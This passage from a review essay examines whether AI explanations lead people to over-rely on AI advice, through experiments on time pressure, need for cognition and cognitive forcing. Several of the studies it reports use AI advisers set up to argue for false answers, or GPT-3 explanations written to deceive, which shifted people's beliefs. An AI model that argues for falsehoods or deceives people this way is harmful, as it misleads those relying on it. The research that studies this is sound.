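Another possibility is that some participants counted as overreliant even though they had read the explanation and evaluated it correctly. About half of the cases involved an inferior medicine, and the reason given for it was true. A participant could check that the alien had low blood pressure, find that the medicine was acceptable, and move on without looking for a better one, and a timer would give them a reason to do so.

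### Hotel reviews with a 30-second limit

Haduong and Smith ran the closest test of the prediction, because some of their participants received advice without an explanation. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, once before the AI's advice and once after. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw words highlighted with LIME, and a third read a narrative explanation of under 50 words written by ChatGPT.

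Every participant judged some reviews under ordinary conditions, some with a 30-second limit, and some for a bonus that shrank with each wrong answer. Reading a 50-word narrative at a normal speed would take about 12 of the 30 seconds.

The table shows how time pressure and mental load changed RAIR and RSR. RAIR is the share of their own errors that people corrected by following right advice, and RSR is the share of their own right answers that they kept when the advice was wrong. Each change is relative to the same group under ordinary conditions.

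| Explanation | RAIR, shrinking bonus | RSR, shrinking bonus | RAIR, 30 seconds | RSR, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell | Little change | Fell |
| Highlights | Rose | Little change | Fell | Fell |
| Narrative | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the time limit, only the narrative group had statistically significant changes. Its RAIR (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons) and RSR (p = 0.009) both fell.

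Under ordinary conditions, the narratives had improved both ratios, with readers correcting more of their own errors and giving up fewer of their right answers. Across all conditions, the narrative group had significantly higher RSR and final accuracy than each of the other two groups. The competence-cue account predicts the opposite, since an explanation that merely signals competence should make people give up more right answers. Readers with enough time may have compared the narrative with the review and noticed when the two did not match.

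The time limit eliminated this advantage, much as distraction in a 1976 study made strong and weak arguments closer in persuasiveness. In both cases, people were less able to use the content they were given.

A growing competence cue is harder to find in the results. To see why, suppose a reader disagrees with the AI on 20 reviews, and the AI is right about 10 of them.

| Situation | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | RAIR | RSR |
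|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Hurried, relying more on a cue | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Hurried, less able to judge the advice | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 60% |

A stronger cue would make people switch to the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, so RAIR would rise and RSR would fall. In the narrative group both ratios fell, as in the last row. People became worse at telling right advice from wrong, with no clear sign that they followed more advice overall.

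Haduong and Smith nevertheless conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI. The fall in RSR fits this conclusion, but the fall in RAIR does not. One participant's comment about the timed reviews also fits: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But the participant mentioned only the AI's decision, which people can copy without noticing whether it comes with a reason.

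Haduong and Smith did not test whether the effect of time pressure depended on the type of explanation. Their statistical models included the two as separate factors, with no interaction term. RSR also fell among people under time pressure who saw no explanation, though not significantly. Even if RSR did fall more in the narrative group, the cause might have been information overload, since they had more to read in the same 30 seconds.

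The highlights raise a separate problem for the account. Under ordinary conditions, people who saw the highlights corrected fewer of their own errors than people who saw no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found the reverse with the same method and a similar interface. Haduong and Smith suspect their highlights lowered trust in the advice because some made no sense to readers. For example, LIME marked the word "is" in one review as a sign that the review was genuine.

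In the 2024 personnel-selection experiments, highlights did not significantly change how people responded to right and wrong advice, with or without a time limit. But the timed and untimed conditions were in separate experiments, so comparing them is a weaker test than randomly assigning people to a time limit.

In Haduong and Smith's data, people who reported more trust in the AI adviser had lower RAIR and higher RSR, meaning they followed right advice less often and resisted wrong advice more often. The competence-cue account predicts instead that people with more trust will accept more of both. Participants rated their trust at the end of the experiment, so the correlation is only a loose check on the account.

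### Losing money for wrong answers

The shrinking bonus should have had the opposite effect to the time limit. It gave people a reason to think, which under the ELM should make them rely less on cues.

It made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. But those who read narratives abandoned more of their correct answers than under ordinary conditions (p = 0.016 after correction), and overall performance barely changed.

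Haduong and Smith suggest that the threat of losing money made people more sceptical of narrative explanations, which can sound generic. For example, one of ChatGPT's reasons was that a review "overly praises the hotel without mentioning any potential downsides". Scepticism would explain why people followed less of the right advice, but not why they also accepted more of the wrong advice, because sceptical people should have kept more of their own right answers.

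Alternatively, the penalty may have made people anxious as well as motivated. Psychologists call this "choking" when the pressure to do well makes performance worse. In the ELM's terms, the penalty may have increased people's motivation to think but reduced their ability to. Haduong and Smith mention choking only in connection with the time limit, so this explanation of the bonus results is a guess.

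The first version of the paper included an experiment whose results looked more encouraging. It gave people no explanations and compared fixed pay with a bonus that fell with each error. The analysis covered 85 people. When each error cost 80 cents of a possible $2, people corrected more of their own mistakes by following right advice than people on fixed pay did (p = 0.008), and they resisted wrong advice about as well. When each error cost 10 cents of a possible $1, people resisted wrong advice less than those on fixed pay did (p = 0.013).

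These effects were tiny. The first had a rank correlation of 0.023, on a scale where 0 means two groups do not differ and 1 means they do not overlap. The title of that version stated that performance pressure "improves" decisions made with AI. Haduong and Smith rejected that hypothesis after the later experiment with 302 people.

### When the pressure comes

The effect of time pressure may also depend on which part of the decision people have to rush. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to give a final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final answer. The effect of the time to study the problem differed from task to task.

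Hurrying people at the last stage made them follow the AI less. Both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from the second alien experiment make sense if people in a hurry choose whichever answer takes the least effort. That is usually the AI's answer when its advice comes first, but their own answer if they have already given one. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first responses.

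This complicates the prediction for explanations. If people have to answer before they see the advice, a tight time limit on their final decision could reduce the presence effect, because they may not look at the explanation at all. Even a cue that needs little thought has to be noticed. An experiment that shows the advice and the explanation from the start would test the prediction better. The experiment with the aliens did this, but it had no group without explanations.

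### Mental load and long tasks

Time limits make people faster, but they also make them anxious and leave them less time to read. A second task, like watching for the flashing Xs in the 1976 experiment, is a better way to reduce careful thought because it doesn't shorten the reading time. A researcher might have people remember an eight-digit number while they consider the AI's advice, then check whether this changes the effect of the explanation.

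None of the experiments on AI advice described so far did this. Haduong and Smith list multi-tasking among the pressures that researchers should study next. Researchers more often ask participants afterwards how demanding the task felt. A person may report a high load because they examined the explanation closely, or because they found it confusing and gave up, so the rating cannot show that load caused them to accept the advice.

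Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is related to mental load but is not the same. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested the working memory of 215 people in 2024 by having them remember where numbers had appeared on a grid. Participants then read about three AI systems, which detected skin cancer, chose posts for a social media feed, and set car insurance prices. They rated how important it was to them to understand each system's decisions.

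Liebherr and colleagues expected people with better working memory to want explanations more, because they would have the mental capacity to think about them. They found no significant relationship for any of the three systems. The subject did matter, as people wanted explanations more for skin cancer and insurance than for social media.

Liebherr and colleagues use the ELM to interpret the difference between subjects, saying that higher stakes lead people to seek out detailed reasons. But nobody in the study received advice, and people who want an explanation may not read it. The study also measured a lasting difference between people. To show the effect of load, researchers would have to vary the load on similar people.

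Long experiments may create something like mental load by tiring people. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether the length of typical experiments causes some of the overreliance researchers observe. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, gave each person 50 beer or book reviews.

Zhang and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the conditions included LIME highlights. Some participants completed the task in one sitting, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance throughout.

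In the groups that did everything in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. People were evidently putting in less effort, but practice would also have made them faster, and they may have come to trust the AI more.

If explanations work as a cue, people who saw highlights should have become more overreliant than people who didn't see them as effort declined. In the single-sitting groups, highlights made almost no difference (0.3 percentage points, p = 0.93), and overreliance rose at the same rate with and without them.

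The predicted pattern did appear among people who worked in short sessions. Their overreliance rose by about 1.5 points per block with highlights and fell by about half a point per block without them, a significant difference (p = 0.003). But the short sessions were meant to limit fatigue, so the highlights should have mattered more in the long sitting. The short sessions may have failed to prevent fatigue, since some participants complained about how many there were.

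Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this result because each of the four groups had only about 12 people. The p-value is also too low because it comes from a trend fitted to each group's average in each block, which ignores how much individuals varied. When the researchers compared participants' overall rates of overreliance, neither the highlights (p = 0.48) nor the combination of highlights and sessions (p = 0.35) had a significant effect.

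### How long people look at explanations

The competence-cue account also predicts that people spend little time reading explanations, even without a time limit. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* after noticing that participants in their experiments often moved on within seconds.

The analysis covered 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they looked at a table of information such as grades and debts, gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the AI's predictions. The other three also saw how much each piece of information had influenced the prediction, either as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text.

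People spent 54% as much time on their second answer when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. Compared with seeing no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text.

So people did more than notice that there was a text, which takes only a moment and would not quadruple the time. But they may not have read all of it. Across all four versions, the median time for the second answer was 5.9 seconds, enough to read about 24 words at an ordinary speed.

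Some participants also received an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. Most of them probably missed it, although some may have seen it and been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong. Participants had little reason to read on, because this student was the easiest to judge and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer. The HSM's sufficiency principle would predict this, because agreement can make people confident enough to stop reading.

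Final answers given within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, so the quick participants were not careless about the task itself. The slower answers were probably less accurate because people hesitated over the harder cases.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights made no significant difference. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, all three formats should have raised switching by a similar amount, since they conveyed the same kind of information. The text and the chart also held people's attention longest, which suggests people found something in them convincing.

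People with no previous experience of AI came much closer to what the competence-cue account describes. When they read text explanations, they switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The comparison was exploratory, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the difference between right and wrong advice within these groups. Still, the pattern fits the HSM's idea that a rule of thumb depends on what people have learned, since those who have used AI systems may know that they can give fluent reasons for wrong answers.

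Reading times also affect what researchers can learn from experiments in which people answer twice. RAIR and RSR count only the trials on which the person and the AI disagree, which are also the trials on which people look at the explanation longest. The explanations people barely read mostly accompany answers they already share with the AI. An explanation for a shared answer cannot lead anyone to abandon a right answer, but it may help a wrong one persist. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathologists, calls this false confirmation. In Spillner and colleagues' data, people changed their answer in fewer than 1% of the cases in which it matched the AI's.

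## Do motivation and a liking for thinking protect people?

According to both persuasion theories, people rely less on cues when they care about getting a judgement right. Researchers can test this by trying to make everyone care more. Haduong and Smith did so by taking away money for wrong answers, but found no clear benefit. Researchers can also compare people who differ in need for cognition, which is how much they like effortful thinking. If explanations work as a cue, people who enjoy such thinking should be misled less than people who dislike it.

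### Measuring a liking for thinking

Psychologists measure need for cognition by asking people how well a series of statements describes them. Agreeing with "I would prefer complex to simple problems" raises the score, and agreeing with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" lowers it. The questionnaire that Cacioppo and Petty published in 1982 had 34 statements. Studies of AI advice often use only four or six, and split participants at the median into a high and a low group. The score reflects how much people say they enjoy thinking, so someone with a high score may still reason poorly.

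The ELM predicts that high scorers will respond more to the quality of the arguments and less to cues, because they examine arguments of their own accord. A good argument should therefore persuade them more than it persuades other people.

Suppose low scorers accept wrong AI advice 50% of the time without an explanation and 62% with one. If high scorers accept it 40% and 42% of the time, explanations raise their acceptance by only 2 points instead of 12, which is the interaction the competence-cue account predicts. If high scorers accept it 40% and 52% of the time, they are more resistant to advice in general, but explanations sway them just as much as low scorers. An experiment on AI advice in which everyone sees an explanation cannot distinguish these cases.

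### The 1983 finding and its replications

The founding evidence comes from an experiment that Cacioppo, Petty and Morris published in 1983. They recruited students who scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition and had them read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams at their university. The students rated the arguments and their persuasiveness. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, but the difference was larger among high scorers. This interaction accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 29%.

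In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment as part of a project testing ten psychological findings at 20 North American universities. Among 2,365 students, strong arguments again got better ratings than weak ones, but need for cognition made no difference to the gap (p = 0.72). The interaction accounted for about 0.005% of the variation in ratings, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.2%.

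One possible reason for the missing interaction is that the students filled in a short version of the questionnaire, which was less reliable than the original (0.67 against 0.87). A less reliable measure makes a real effect look smaller, but a drop of this size would shrink an effect of 17% only to about 13%. Ebersole and colleagues also repeated the analysis with just the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as in the 1983 study, and still found no interaction.

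The arguments themselves are a more plausible explanation for the replication's different result. In the 1983 study, the difference between strong and weak arguments accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings, compared with 3.3% in the replication. If readers barely notice which arguments are better, a liking for thinking can have little effect on how they rate them. However, Ebersole and colleagues point out that the interaction between argument strength and liking for thinking was no larger, and if anything smaller, at the universities where argument strength mattered more.

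Petty and Cacioppo replied with a list of possible flaws in the replication, and in 2017 Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them. A revised procedure produced the interaction, while the Many Labs 3 procedure again did not. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), by members of the Many Labs 3 team, repeated this comparison at several sites. The interaction appeared with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found and not significantly larger than with the Many Labs 3 procedure. *Many Labs 5* (2020), a later project on whether expert review of the methods makes replications more successful, did not include the 1983 experiment.

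The effect of need for cognition is therefore probably real but much smaller than it first seemed, and it may depend on the materials. Small interactions take large samples to detect. Detecting an effect of 17% with 80% probability would take about 40 people. An effect of 2% would take nearly 400, and one of 0.2%, the largest effect consistent with the Many Labs 3 results, would take about 3,900. An experiment on AI advice with 200 participants could easily miss the interaction even if the ELM is right.

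### Forcing people to think

If people rarely examine AI advice on their own, designers could add an interface step that makes them think before they can accept it. This is called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to explicitly rule out an alternative.

Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a substitute with a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates, each from a list of about ten.

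A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most. Participants could discover this by comparing the AI's list with the picture.

Some participants worked without the AI. Two simple designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs used cognitive forcing:

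- **On demand.** Participants saw the advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** Participants chose first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their choice.
- **Wait.** Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Each person used two designs, one in each half of the experiment. The table groups the two simple designs together and the three forcing designs together, because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences within either group.

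| Outcome | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). On the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong.

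Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals. It raised the share of correct removals by 19 points when the AI was wrong, so it must have lowered that share when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing seems to have made people both better at catching the AI's errors and somewhat less willing to follow it in general.

In experiments on overreliance, participants usually answer twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. This is the same procedure as the update design, so many of those experiments already include a form of cognitive forcing.

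Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system again, but neither difference was significant.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They base this on the finding that participants who trusted and liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could also arise if people liked the system less because they noticed the AI's mistakes.

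### Who benefited from forcing?

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking, so they measured need for cognition with four items and analysed high and low scorers separately. The table shows what each group did when the AI was wrong.

| Outcome when the AI was wrong | High scorers, simple | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, simple | Low scorers, forcing |
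|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed some other ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Made the best swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance, by 20 points, among people who scored high in need for cognition. The 13-point drop among low scorers was not significant. Only the high scorers made significantly more of the best swaps under forcing. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefits people high in need for cognition more.

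This fits the theory poorly. High scorers are supposed to examine advice without prompting, so forcing should help them less than it helps low scorers, who are supposed to rely on cues.

One reply is that forcing gives people time and opportunity to think, but not the skill or the interest. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for advice can spend the time looking at something else. A high scorer is more likely to spend it studying the meal, and may also be better at the task. Across all the meals, high scorers made the best swap 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers. Forcing might therefore help only people whose own thinking can improve their choices.

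This reply doesn't explain why high scorers didn't check the advice when nothing forced them to. Perhaps an answer with reasons made them confident enough to stop, as the HSM's sufficiency principle would allow. Or perhaps they judged that checking was not worth the effort, which would fit Vasconcelos et al.'s argument that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation.

But the difference between the groups may not be real, and Buçinca and colleagues don't report testing it. The falls of 20 and 13 points differ by 7 points, with a standard error of about 11, and the gains for the best swaps differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 4. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the two groups gained almost equally on the share of right removals.

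The difference was larger with simple explanations, and it was the opposite of what the ELM predicts. High scorers copied the AI's mistake 77% of the time and low scorers only 50%. High scorers also seem to have followed more of the AI's correct advice, about 85% against 57% judging from the averages, which suggests they were more receptive to the AI whether it was right or wrong.

When low scorers departed from the AI's wrong advice, they usually chose another wrong ingredient, and they found the right one no more often than high scorers did, so they were not necessarily more critical. Some may have been choosing carelessly, since copying an AI's advice takes some attention. In online experiments, a low score might partly reflect a lack of interest in the study, which would make people follow all advice less consistently.

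High scorers trusted the AI less under the forcing designs than under the other designs (3.56 against 3.89), liked the system less and found it more complex. Low scorers gave the two kinds of design similar ratings. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter forcing might suit low scorers, who may need it more and seem to mind it less.

With an explanation in every design that used the AI, none of this shows whether explanations mislead low scorers more than high scorers.

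### Does need for cognition change the effect of an explanation?

Vasconcelos et al. directly tested whether need for cognition changes the effect of explanations on overreliance, according to the review of earlier work in Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). People solved mazes with an AI that either did or did not explain its answers. The researchers found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect. However, they tested this only on hard mazes, where most people may have relied on the AI regardless of their need for cognition.

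Cau and Spano also describe two music recommendation studies by Millecamp and colleagues, which concern confidence instead of overreliance. In the first, explanations made people who scored low on need for cognition more confident in the playlists they put together, and high scorers less confident. The competence-cue account would predict something close to this if low scorers took the explanations as reassurance and high scorers looked for faults in them. In the second study, need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. The results might differ because users had to open the explanations themselves in the first study, while the second always displayed them.

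In their own experiment, Cau and Spano had 288 people decide whether to approve eight loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications.

Low and high scorers both ranked the applicant's details as most important, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy third. Low scorers had been expected to base their decisions more on the prediction than on the explanation. The ranking doesn't fit the idea that low scorers notice an explanation but ignore its content, though people may not know what influenced them.

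Among the 192 people who saw explanations, high and low scorers were about equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the task about equally hard. This comparison leaves out the people who saw no explanation, so it doesn't test whether explanations affected the two groups differently. It also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it could hide a difference in overreliance.

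Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later looked at overreliance itself. They combined data on 242 people from the loan experiment and an experiment on screening job applicants. They compared feature-based explanations with model-centric ones, which gave rules or summaries of how the AI reached its decisions.

The analysis covered 133 decisions on which the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. The odds of copying the AI's mistake were about 60% lower with feature-based explanations than with model-centric ones among low scorers, but about twice as high among high scorers. The interaction was barely significant (p = 0.041), and with so few decisions it could easily be due to chance.

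If the result is real, it fits the competence-cue account poorly. If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, its type should not matter, yet it seemed to matter to low scorers. The result for high scorers is easier to explain, because they may have examined the specific reasons and found them convincing, which is the other way people accept wrong advice under the ELM. Everyone in the analysis saw an explanation, so the experiment tests an interaction with the type of explanation, not with its presence.

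### Partial explanations

Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. Readers have to work out the missing part themselves, so they may notice when it doesn't lead to the AI's answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments on this idea. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

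Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This is a problem for the reasoning behind partial explanations, because if people ignored explanations unless something forced them to think, full explanations should have helped little.

Full explanations may have worked so well because of the tasks. Anyone can add up the lengths along a suggested path and compare the total with another route, so checking a complete chain of reasons may take less effort than filling in missing steps. An explanation of why a hotel review is fake gives readers much less to check.

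People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better. Some participants received no explanation, so this study, unlike Buçinca and colleagues', could test whether the effect of an explanation depends on need for cognition. The result supports the ELM view that people who like thinking make better use of good content. But overreliance fell on average when people saw an explanation, so the study doesn't support the view that the mere presence of an explanation misleads everyone else.

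### Forcing people to question a plan

AI systems now often write a plan before carrying out a task, and users can approve the plan as uncritically as any other advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing also works on these plans, in an experiment with 214 people doing writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind its plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

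Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding. Combining them with questions about changing a step was no better and may have been worse, so more forced thinking does not always help. Participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful, even though these reduced overreliance less. Compared with Buçinca and colleagues' ratings, this is firmer evidence that users are poor judges of which kind of forced thinking protects them.

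Thinking style and other individual differences affected how likely people were to revise their judgement of the AI's work, but overreliance depended mainly on which questions the interface asked. Like Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, this one tests the effect of cognitive forcing, so it cannot show whether a plan or explanation sways low scorers more than high scorers.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Swaroop and colleagues that identified a group of "over-reliers", who put less effort into decisions with AI support and felt less in control of them. This finding links overreliance to low effort but does not show that explanations caused it.

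### Resisting an AI that argues

The clearest evidence that a liking for thinking protects people comes from experiments in which an AI argued with them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of their answers with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes false. In the first three experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire on how easily they are persuaded, and one of its ten parts measured need for cognition, or liking for thinking.

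Across these three experiments, the adviser persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in their need for cognition. Of the ten parts of the questionnaire, this was the only one clearly linked to resistance after Jones and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The link was clear for changes in confidence (p = 0.009) but narrowly missed significance for whether people adopted the adviser's answer (p = 0.054).

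Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the adviser required working through fluent arguments full of information, and that low scorers may have been less willing to make the effort. In line with this, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting, although they had initially answered more questions correctly.

But the analysis measures resistance to right and wrong advice together, so it doesn't show that high scorers were better at telling the two apart. A stubborn person and a discerning one would both count as resistant. The ELM predicts that high scorers are easier to persuade when the arguments are good, but testing this would require separate results for true and false answers.

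In the third experiment, some participants talked with the adviser, while others saw only a hint naming the supposedly correct answer. In the last round, the adviser or hint always contradicted a correct answer that the participant felt confident about. When participants had not learned whether earlier advice was right, hints changed their minds 16% to 19% of the time, and conversations did so 38% to 48% of the time.

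This is strong evidence that people give up more right answers when an AI argues for a wrong one than when it only states it. However, the adviser that argued could also reply to objections and flatter people, so the conditions differed in more than the arguments. People also responded to more than the fact that it gave reasons. In earlier rounds without feedback, the adviser won people over 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Bare hints showed no such advantage for true answers, so something in the conversations seems to have helped people recognise good answers.

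To test the competence-cue account, Jones and colleagues would have to check whether the gap between conversations and hints was wider for people who scored low on need for cognition. Their analysis combines the experiments and doesn't make this comparison, so it shows only a general resistance to advice.

The protection is also modest. A person one standard deviation above the average and a person one standard deviation below it would differ by about 8 points in how often the adviser persuaded them. Telling people after each round whether the advice had been right made a much bigger difference. In the third experiment, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of people who received no feedback, but only 21% of people who did.

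## Where does the competence-cue account fit the data poorly?

The competence-cue account predicts that people who don't check an explanation will respond to its presence and largely ignore its content. But in some experiments, the content made a clear difference. Other experiments suggest reasons why people might over-rely on an AI even if they don't think it is competent.

### Reading the argument and believing it

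The simplest rival explanation is that people read the reasons and find them convincing. In Kim and colleagues' controlled experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional language model. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this and never found out whether their own answers were right. ChatGPT wrote each explanation, a paragraph supporting a right or wrong answer. Some answers also came with links to three websites.

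| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones, probably because the researchers chose difficult questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Averaged over answers with and without links, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%. The competence-cue account predicts this rise, and 28 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no explanation.

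By contrast, adding links to answers without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. If the links had only made Theta look competent, agreement with both should have risen. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those without links. People who click may be more careful anyway, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the websites.

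The effect of accurate links shows that people who know little about a subject will sometimes check an answer if they have something to check it against. This doesn't directly contradict the account, which is about explanations rather than links.

People's responses to self-contradictory explanations are a greater problem for the account. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was contradictory (p = 0.002). If only the presence of an explanation mattered, these rates should have been about the same.

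A defender of the account could reply that about 70% of people still accepted an answer when its explanation undermined it. People also rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 for how well they justified the answer, a little below the 5.59 for consistent explanations and well above the average of about 3.4 for wrong answers with no explanation. Most readers seem to have given Theta some credit for offering a reason.

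The credit did not show up in their decisions, however. People agreed with unexplained wrong answers 73.2% of the time, so they agreed no more often when given a contradictory explanation than when given none. Perhaps the presence of an explanation persuaded some readers while the contradiction put off about as many others. Or the wrong answers to the three questions may have been less believable to begin with. The researchers can't rule this out, because the contradictions arose by chance and the same questions were not tested with consistent explanations.

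*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its reasons. In 11,780 judgements, 589 people rated statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Some saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The feedback was either honest or deceptive, meaning that it supported the wrong verdict.

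A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than the verdict alone did. Most of the influence on false headlines thus came from the verdict, so an AI can influence people substantially without giving reasons.

Deceptive explanations moved people's beliefs further than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional, as fake news often is. A simpler possible explanation is that people who already lean towards the truth have further to move when the AI argues against it, so the difference need not mean that the deceptive arguments were better. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

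Danry and colleagues' analysis of logic is more informative. They classed an explanation as logically valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was, and invalid otherwise. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one (p = 0.02). The researchers found no sign that invalid explanations for false headlines persuaded anyone. The invalid explanations still looked like reasons, so they should have persuaded people if the mere presence of reasons were enough.

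One reply is that readers can dismiss an explanation that looks irrelevant without working through its logic. The cue is then a plausible-looking explanation, not just any explanation. This change weakens the account, because people have to take in some of the content to judge whether it looks plausible. The account fits the data better for true headlines that the AI called false, where the validity of the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

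Danry and colleagues also found little evidence that careful thinkers were less swayed by deceptive explanations. Scores on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer, did not significantly change the explanations' effect. People who said they knew more about a false headline's subject believed it more after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02), although the ELM implies that knowledge should help people find fault with a bad argument. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

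### Deciding whether to check

Vasconcelos et al. argue that people weigh whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, even if they are not fully aware of it. People can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the answer, or accept the answer unchecked. These options differ in effort and in the chance of being right, and people tend to choose the one with the best balance of the two.

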